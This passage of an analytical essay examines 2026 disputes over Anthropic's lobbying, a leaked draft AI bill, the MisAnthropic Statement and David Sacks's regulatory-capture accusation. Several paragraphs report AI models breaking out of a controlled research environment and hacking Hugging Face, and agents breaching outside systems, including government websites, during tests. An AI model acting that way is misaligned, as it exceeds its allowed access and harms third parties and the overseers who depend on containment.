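A month later, the criticism shifted from the bill to the company. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call on people to oppose its "reckless attempt to amass power", which they think the company excuses as serving a greater good. The center wrote in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it was challenging the gap between the company's safety branding and its conduct. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that the public offering raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and that the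 statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

Constantin (2026) reports the center's three reasons in *'Not a safe AI company'*. First, Anthropic warns that AI systems able to build better AI systems could escape human control, but presents that same prospect to investors as a core advantage. Second, in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. Third, it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The October draft was a recent and very public example of the third reason, but it can't account for the whole statement because the other two reasons don't concern legislation.

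The signatories include people who have spent years attacking each other. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who as "Beff Jezos" founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the programmer George Hotz also signed. Other signatories include Harvard law professors, Fields medalists, the head of the Authors Guild, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Joe Allen, the *War Room* writer who helped start Humans First. Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

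The statement accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation" but doesn't say whether the regulation was too strict or too lax, which let people with different complaints sign it together. Elmore could read it as saying that the company weakens safety laws, while an investor in open-source software could read it as saying that the company wants laws to cripple open-source competitors, which is close to what Sacks had said. The center's own explanation supports Elmore's reading, but signatories endorsed only the statement. Some also had a commercial reason to want Anthropic's reputation to suffer. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

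The website names about ninety signatories. They don't include Brad Carson, whose Public First network had taken $40 million from Anthropic, or any of the six people whose criticism of the draft drew attention in October. None of those named gives Encode, LawAI or Americans for Responsible Innovation as an affiliation. Any of the missing people could be among the hundreds of signatories the site doesn't name, and a person can decline to sign a statement for many reasons, including its wording. Still, Encode had just attacked Anthropic's bill in strong language, and a group that expects to need the company's support for the next state law has an obvious reason not to tell the public to reject the company altogether.

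### Amodei's account in December

Amodei himself answered the complaints about legislation in early December, in a post on X of more than 2,200 words prompted by another criticism from Bullock. According to *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Bullock had written that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about frontier AI legislation, but that people should by now judge the company on what it did. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) carries a full translation of Amodei's post.

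He took responsibility for two mistakes in the draft. Anthropic should not have packaged the language so that it looked like a complete bill, and the text on preemption was too broad. He also said he had not read the draft. It was a quick attempt to turn the June framework into legal language for the offices that had asked, and he had never thought of it as a serious effort to pass a law. He said he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington if it had been one.

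This account fits some of the evidence. It matches Cimino's version of how the draft began, and Amodei can hardly have chosen the clause to enrich Anthropic if he hadn't read it. But other people at Anthropic wrote the clause and took it to Congress. When the draft leaked, a spokesperson told reporters that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), which sounds like a request for legislation. If Amodei's description is accurate, Anthropic was asking Congress to override three state safety laws in a document he considered too minor to read, and safety advocates had little reason to be reassured by that.

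He defended the court procedure, which he did not list among the mistakes, saying that it looks lenient but may turn out strict. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models doesn't need a careful process and may end up approving them casually, while officials who must justify themselves to a judge tend to be more rigorous. He presented this as an insight from Anthropic's experience of training and releasing models that outsiders might mistake for corporate interest, though he acknowledged that the company had some bias.

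The argument has some merit, but he gave no example of an agency that behaved this way, and it supports judicial review in general rather than the version in the draft. A judge can demand good reasons from Commerce without ignoring the evaluator's opinion, and can do so after the model is offline. He also did not explain why the judge had to weigh only the harm from blocking.

There is also evidence that Anthropic had a settled preference for this procedure. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to…*, relaying reporting by Punchbowl, says that disagreements with Anthropic had put a Senate agreement on AI risk on hold. Anthropic wanted to require companies to disclose risks publicly, and it objected to giving Commerce an ongoing power to seek injunctions. The preference goes back at least to 2024. In *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a LessWrong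 discussion, a commenter called "particularly concerning" a passage in which Anthropic asked legislators to rely on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement. Amodei says in his December post that he wrote most of the letter proposing those amendments. The June framework had seemed to abandon that position, but the October draft partly returned to it.

In much of the rest of the post, Amodei defended the company's record and claimed more influence than he ever had in public. He said Anthropic had prepared a stronger early draft of what became SB 53, but the bill had to be weakened so that at least one other large company would stay neutral. After SB 53 passed, Anthropic promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. It also played a key part in the Illinois law. He thought this activity was one reason parts of the government had been hostile to the company.

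In October 2025, answering Sacks, Amodei had said that Anthropic disagreed with the administration about a single amendment and supported a modest law. Fourteen months later, answering someone who thought Anthropic did too little, he described its work in half a dozen states. Both accounts may be true, since most of the state campaigns came after Sacks's post. But Amodei had a reason to sound modest the first time and influential the second, so the December account is better evidence of what Anthropic attempted than of how much it caused. It does give Sacks's claim about state laws more support than he had when he made it. 凤凰网 reports that the post drew nearly 1.9 million views and much anger from people asking why the head of a private company was designing American law. One of them, Alexey Fateev, wrote that everything Amodei did was meant to win Anthropic more power over who may develop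 AI.

Amodei had already written that, while working on SB 1047, he read public choice economics to find out whether the talk of regulatory capture was sound. He concluded that capture is real in some industries, but that critics of AI regulation were applying the idea in a way that made almost no sense. He did not discuss the version of the charge that could be made against the October draft, that a company was weakening the rules that bind it.

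### Two accusations with opposite remedies

Fateev's and Calvin's complaints both depend on Anthropic putting its own interests first. Sacks thought the company wanted too much regulation, because rules would burden startups and leave Anthropic ahead, while the advocates thought it wanted too little, because strong rules would bind Anthropic. Someone persuaded by Sacks would want Congress to override state AI laws and put little in their place, whereas someone persuaded by Calvin would keep the state laws, license the evaluators and let the government stop a model sooner.

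Anthropic can't satisfy both sides. If it had dropped its objection to a strong Commerce Department in October, it would have pleased Bullock and Mowshowitz but strengthened Sacks's case. Abandoning its state campaigns would have weakened his case but displeased them.

The draft is much better evidence for the advocates' charge than for Sacks's. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would want expensive audits, strict licensing and a regulator whose approval newcomers must wait for, but Anthropic proposed cheap audits and no licensing or approval requirement. It also proposed to override state laws, which was Sacks's own policy. The advocates were alleging what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, where a firm weakens rules that protect the public. They would still have to show intent, and the evidence for that is mixed. Hashim inferred the motive from the text, but Anthropic's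 fear of arbitrary treatment by the government also explains much of that text, without any wish to leave the public less safe.

Both charges could be true on different occasions. Self-interest could explain why a company might support a California law that costs it little and resist a federal power that could cost it a great deal, but so could a sincere belief that disclosure works and that officials abuse discretionary power. A critic who treats support for regulation and resistance to it as equally good proof of selfishness is no longer testing the company's motives against its conduct.

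### Independence or a broken alliance

Sacks's accusation implied that people who campaigned for state AI laws were serving Anthropic. The most direct test of that idea so far came in October 2026, when Encode's general counsel publicly denounced the company's draft bill. A front for Anthropic would have been expected to defend the draft or keep quiet. Encode spoke out despite accepting donations from Anthropic's employees, and Hashim did so in Transformer, whose main funder is an organization backed by one of Anthropic's investors.

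Some evidence supports the view that the advocates had been allies and then left. Hashim wrote that the draft made Anthropic's safety-first pitch "ring hollow", which suggests he had thought the pitch had some merit. Calvin's anger is easier to understand if he had expected better. Encode and Anthropic had also wanted the same result in California and Illinois, and their people had worked for it together.

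Anthropic and safety advocates were quarrelling before the draft, which suggests that they were not a disciplined alliance with the company as senior partner. In his December post, Amodei complains that safety advocates attacked Anthropic over SB 1047 in 2024 because they misread the politics. He blames them for pushing too strong a bill and helping to create the coalition against regulation that followed. In the autumn of 2025, Mowshowitz defended Clark's sincerity but called the company a disappointment to people trying to pass bills. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of…*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a long critique whose author considered Anthropic's governance weak, opaque and open to pressure from investors, and accused a co-founder of lying about the company's severance agreements.

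The advocates who had worked with Anthropic seem to have agreed with it about particular bills and not much more. They and Anthropic both supported SB 53 and SB 315, but when Anthropic proposed a federal law that would have canceled both, the advocates opposed it. Their demands had also grown. Mowshowitz said he would now reject a compromise he might once have accepted, and Hashim thought the summer's incidents had made a stronger law possible. Each side had moved away from the other, over questions about courts, evaluators and state powers that Sacks had never raised.

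For the partners in state campaigns, "break" may be too strong a word. In December, Amodei addressed Bullock as someone with the same goals and thanked him and his colleagues for their work on strong safeguards. He promised that Anthropic would back mandatory testing, waiting periods before AI builds its successors, and federal rules that serve mainly as a floor for the states. Bullock had asked to judge the company by its actions, which he can do when Congress and the states take up bills in 2027.

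## Who repeated the accusation in 2026, and what else was changing the coalition

Sacks left his White House job in spring 2026 for a seat on the president's science and technology council, but he kept accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture. In October 2025 he had blamed the company for a set of state laws. By the end of November 2026 he had extended the accusation to federal rules, which several of Anthropic's rivals were also asking for.

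### How the claim changed

*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the August version of the accusation came out of *All-In*, a podcast Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said on the show that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks called the reported prediction "hubristic" and repeated that Anthropic was using fear to get rules that only it could easily follow. His newer worries were about open-source models, which anyone can download and run, and a federal regulator, a "DMV for AI", which he thought would leave American models waiting for approval while Chinese ones went ahead.

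Amodei replied that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slowed the frontier companies and helped smaller ones. Kahn mostly agreed, pointing out that restaurant chains probably cope with regulation better than family restaurants do, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison works only if complying with AI rules costs a small company about as little as a kitchen inspection costs a restaurant.

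On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that the leading labs slow down together and give outside evaluators desks in their offices to check that they did. He named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as a suitable evaluator. Sacks now said the labs wanted to "form a cartel" and that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The conservative columnist Erick Erickson quotes both remarks in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026).

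The word "cartel" has some justification, because antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing on how fast to release new products. Amodei acknowledged the problem when he asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" the discussions.

Sacks also argued, more simply, that the companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, a challenge Bolt (2026) put in the headline *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. These pauses partly prove Sacks's point, but they also suggest that the companies' concern is real, because pausing is expensive. The labs wanted a general slowdown because a lab that stops alone falls behind the others. Anthropic was badly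 placed to make this argument, since in February it had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

Sacks was milder about Anthropic's draft bill. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his 17 October post, which said some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He objected that the draft treated any model above 10^25 computing operations as a frontier model, which he thought would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. This argument is better than his case against SB 53, whose threshold is ten times higher. If a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million, one of 10^25 costs roughly $10 million, which plenty of startups can raise. A bill with the lower threshold would cover them unless it also exempted companies with little revenue.

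Amodei published a fuller plan for Congress on 30 November. It would require risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. It would also let the government block training or release. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Sacks's reply that the plan was "regulatory capture", because the requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

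Whether developers of small models would bear those costs depends on which models Congress decides to cover, and Amodei usually proposes exempting small ones. But Sacks's accusation had a stronger basis than in 2025, because Amodei's plan, unlike SB 53, would let the government block the training of a model, which is close to the control of entry that Stigler described. Sacks still had no evidence that Anthropic meant to harm the public, and the government could use the same power against Anthropic.

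### Who else took it up

The accusation combines two claims, that the fear is commercially motivated and that the rules would protect the companies asking for them. People outside Sacks's circle tended to adopt only one of these claims.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, adopted the first part of the accusation. In a podcast he accused Anthropic of using fear to market its powerful model Mythos, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. In July the Washington Examiner reported a security expert's view that Anthropic's warnings were "pure hype" (Crilly, 2026, *Security expert*). Neither complaint is about regulatory capture, because a company can use fear to sell a product without wanting any law. Altman also endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown within hours of its publication in September, which shows how separate the two parts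 of the accusation are.

The second part of the accusation spread more widely. In July, Axios reported critics' fear that safety rules might entrench OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already had the lawyers and security teams to handle a complex certification process. Critics could worry about this effect without alleging that the labs had planned it. Later that month, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs asked the government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists regulatory capture first among the criticisms that followed. After Amodei's November plan, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that perhaps the labs "just want regulation to cement their market position". Economists have made similar arguments about industries since Stigler, so all of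 these critics could have reached the idea without Sacks.

Conservative writers stayed closer to him. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, told *National Review*'s readers that Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Erickson went much further and applied the accusation to the whole safety movement. He wrote that the first three people to promote a researcher's resignation from Anthropic that month run groups supported by a fund that directs the donations of Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. The researcher had also received a scholarship from Dustin Moskovitz's foundation in 2022. Erickson concluded that Anthropic's owners "also fund the movement demanding that Anthropic be regulated". He expected the same donors' nonprofits to advise any new agency, and he thought the rival with the most to lose was Meta, a large company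 rather than a startup.

The funding connections should be disclosed, but they don't show that the donors gave instructions. It would be odd for investors to arrange a resignation that embarrassed their company a few weeks before it filed to go public. Erickson also mentions that 76 percent of sampled accounts that reposted the announcement were foreign, which means little on a platform where most users live outside the United States.

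His better point was that Amodei's September essay didn't mention liability, which, unlike the fixed cost of an audit, grows with the harm a product does. One might expect a company that wanted to be held responsible to ask for liability. But an omission from one essay is weak evidence, and according to Cimino, Anthropic's October draft left the states' common law on liability in place.

Legislators who were frustrated with Anthropic mostly had complaints other than regulatory capture. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers and White House advisers had come to see AI leaders as a political liability. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, thought the industry was out of touch with ordinary Americans, and Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said people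 couldn't trust billionaires to keep them safe. Administration officials objected to Anthropic's delay in telling them that its models had caused safety incidents on government websites. Amodei did not mention the incidents when he attended a gathering with Trump in late September, and the company told officials only on 8 October. "They were hiding the ball," one official said. Anthropic said it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete.

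### The administration's own alarm

Officials who had dismissed fear of AI as exaggerated began acting on it in spring 2026. Platformer reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120 because the model was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems. Platformer's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. By early May the administration was considering a formal review of new models before release, an idea close to the Biden policy that Trump had revoked on his first day back in office. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models.

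Sacks opposed this from outside the White House. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a draft order asked developers to submit certain models at least 90 days before release. Trump put off signing it on 21 May, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order he signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), acknowledges "new national security considerations". It sets up voluntary access for up to 30 days and says nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) credits Sacks with shortening the window and keeping the arrangement voluntary.

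The order's text supports the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026), which called it "small but meaningful", over coverage that called it a drastic change. The larger change came ten days later, when the administration put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and Anthropic shut off access to both. Techdirt's Mike Masnick (2026) mocked the venture capitalists who had accused Biden of wanting to kill powerful models and now cheered Trump for doing it. Sacks can't fairly be accused of that, because he warned that the country was departing from Trump's strategy "at our peril" after the White House also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was describing the administration's unpublished testing framework as "de facto" licensing.

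All this badly damaged the claim that the fear is merely commercial. The officials who restricted Mythos had no stake in Anthropic's sales, and their administration was fighting the company in court. They had good reason to welcome evidence that its warnings were hype, but they decided the model was dangerous enough to limit.

The officials were worried mainly about hacking, though, so their conduct is weak evidence about whether AI could escape human control. They may also have had political motives, since the German Marshall Fund names the midterm elections as one reason for the shift. Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax" in September, then signed a voluntary safety accord with the labs on the 29th.

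The government shut down Anthropic's own newest products for weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company wanted to handicap others. A defender of the accusation could still argue that the restrictions prove the fear campaign worked. The events of the spring did much less to weaken the part of the accusation about who benefits from rules, because a company can write self-serving rules about a real danger.

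### How to separate the accusation from other causes

The accusation was a year old when safety advocates turned against Anthropic's draft bill. That delay makes it an unlikely cause of the break, but still a possible one, because Sacks had repeated it that August and September. Timing is more useful for ruling out causes that came too late. For example, nothing that happened in July 2026 can explain why Humans First relaunched as a purely conservative group in April.

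Critics' stated reasons are also evidence. If a critic of Anthropic explains what is wrong with a particular clause, that clause is the most likely cause of the criticism. But an advocate who distanced herself from the company because she feared looking like a front would be reluctant to admit it, so her silence about Sacks doesn't prove that he had no effect.

The best check is to compare Anthropic with a lab that Sacks hadn't accused. An advocacy group might, for example, have criticized Anthropic twice in the year before the accusation and eight times in the year after. If its criticisms of OpenAI also rose from two to eight, something must have turned it against both labs, and the accusation isn't needed to explain the change. If its criticisms of OpenAI rose only from two to three, five extra criticisms of Anthropic remain to be explained. The accusation could explain them, but so could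 things Anthropic did that year that OpenAI didn't.

Nobody has published such a count. The comparison also becomes less useful over time, because by September 2026 Sacks was accusing OpenAI as well. Bills offer a cleaner comparison. The White House resisted Utah's bill, and it put up similar resistance to the Florida and Missouri bills, which were not modeled on the law Anthropic had endorsed. In September, Florida asked to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Distrust of AI companies was clearly growing in places where Anthropic's reputation could have had little effect on it.

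### What else was changing

Public concern had grown through the year, and Curi cites an autumn poll in which most Americans saw AI as bad for society. This could explain why advocates asked for more in October than they would have accepted a year earlier, and why Bores's opponents thought AI money was worth raising in a debate. It doesn't explain why advocates targeted Anthropic, since voters who dislike AI have no obvious reason to prefer OpenAI.

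The summer's accidents gave advocates a concrete argument. Kahn reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, and that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. In September, AI companies disclosed that their agents had breached other outside systems during tests, including government websites. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that badly built test environments caused these failures and that cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented them. If he is right, the incidents are evidence of carelessness more than of runaway intelligence, but he still thinks Congress could require companies to report them. The incidents are a good explanation for the advocates' larger demands, and Hashim cited them as a reason. But they came too late to affect the New York primary in June, and they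 can't explain hostility to Anthropic in particular, because the best-known accident was OpenAI's.

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because the industry was "gambling with our lives". Erickson says the post drew 165 million views. Two days earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Digital Market Reports wrote that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". People who had trusted the labs' internal safety staff now heard some of those staff say the trust was misplaced. That could easily have added signatures to the November statement, but it explains much less about the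 fight over the draft bill, where the critics argued about courts, evaluators and state powers.

Coxon's complaint also contradicts the accusation, since Sacks thought Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Coxon left because he thought the danger was real and the company was adding to it.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* on 8 October, eight days before the draft leaked. Holly Elmore had urged much the same a year earlier, but Bengio's standing could make the idea respectable among researchers who would never have joined PauseAI. His call might explain why some of them were willing to condemn a lab in November. It explains little about Encode or LawAI, whose staff don't work at labs and whose dispute was about legislation. It also doesn't explain why the statement named only one company, since he addressed people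 at all the frontier companies.

Anthropic's February decision accounts for that better than anything else. A company that commits to pause whatever its rivals do can claim to differ from them. Anthropic gave up part of that claim when it dropped its commitments, and the Center for AI Safety cited the decision as one of its three reasons for calling the company unsafe. But the decision alone didn't break the coalition. Public First Action accepted Anthropic's money that month and again in July, and Encode and Anthropic were still backing the same audit bill in Illinois in the spring. The decision probably mattered more after the summer's incidents had made a promise to pause seem useful and the public offering had drawn attention to what Anthropic was promising investors.

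### The best case on each side

The strongest argument that the accusation mattered is that safety groups then had to prove their independence. Before October 2025, a group could work with Anthropic on a bill and expect most people to judge the bill on its merits. Afterwards, critics could readily cite any agreement between a group and Anthropic as a sign that the group wasn't independent. Amy Kremer had to insist that she was "not for sale", and Sacks challenged METR's independence as soon as Amodei proposed it as an evaluator. That challenge is serious for METR because an evaluator is of little use to people who think it belongs to the company it is testing.

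On this view, the accusation could have led advocates to criticize Anthropic more publicly without being the source of their objections. When the draft bill leaked, a group could attack it loudly to show that it wasn't the front Sacks had described. Encode would probably have opposed the clauses on courts and preemption anyway, but it might have done so in a private memo to congressional staff. But a sincere critic with no interest in Sacks would also have been loud, since the draft would have overridden laws that Encode had spent two years helping to pass.

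One argument against the accusation's influence is that others were already demanding proof of independence. OpenAI had sent its subpoenas to Encode in August 2025, two months before Sacks's post, and the groups would have faced Krishnan's complaint about the movement's donors even if Anthropic had never existed. Other causes are also enough to explain the changes of 2026. The groups' demands grew after the incidents, candidates attacked Bores over money that Anthropic and its staff had actually given, and the November statement relied on things Anthropic had done.

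This second case is more convincing evidence about what the groups wanted, although the accusation may still have affected how loudly they asked for it. If Sacks had changed the advocates' positions, they should have moved at least a little towards him, by asking for fewer rules or no longer supporting the state laws he disliked, but on the draft bill they moved further away.
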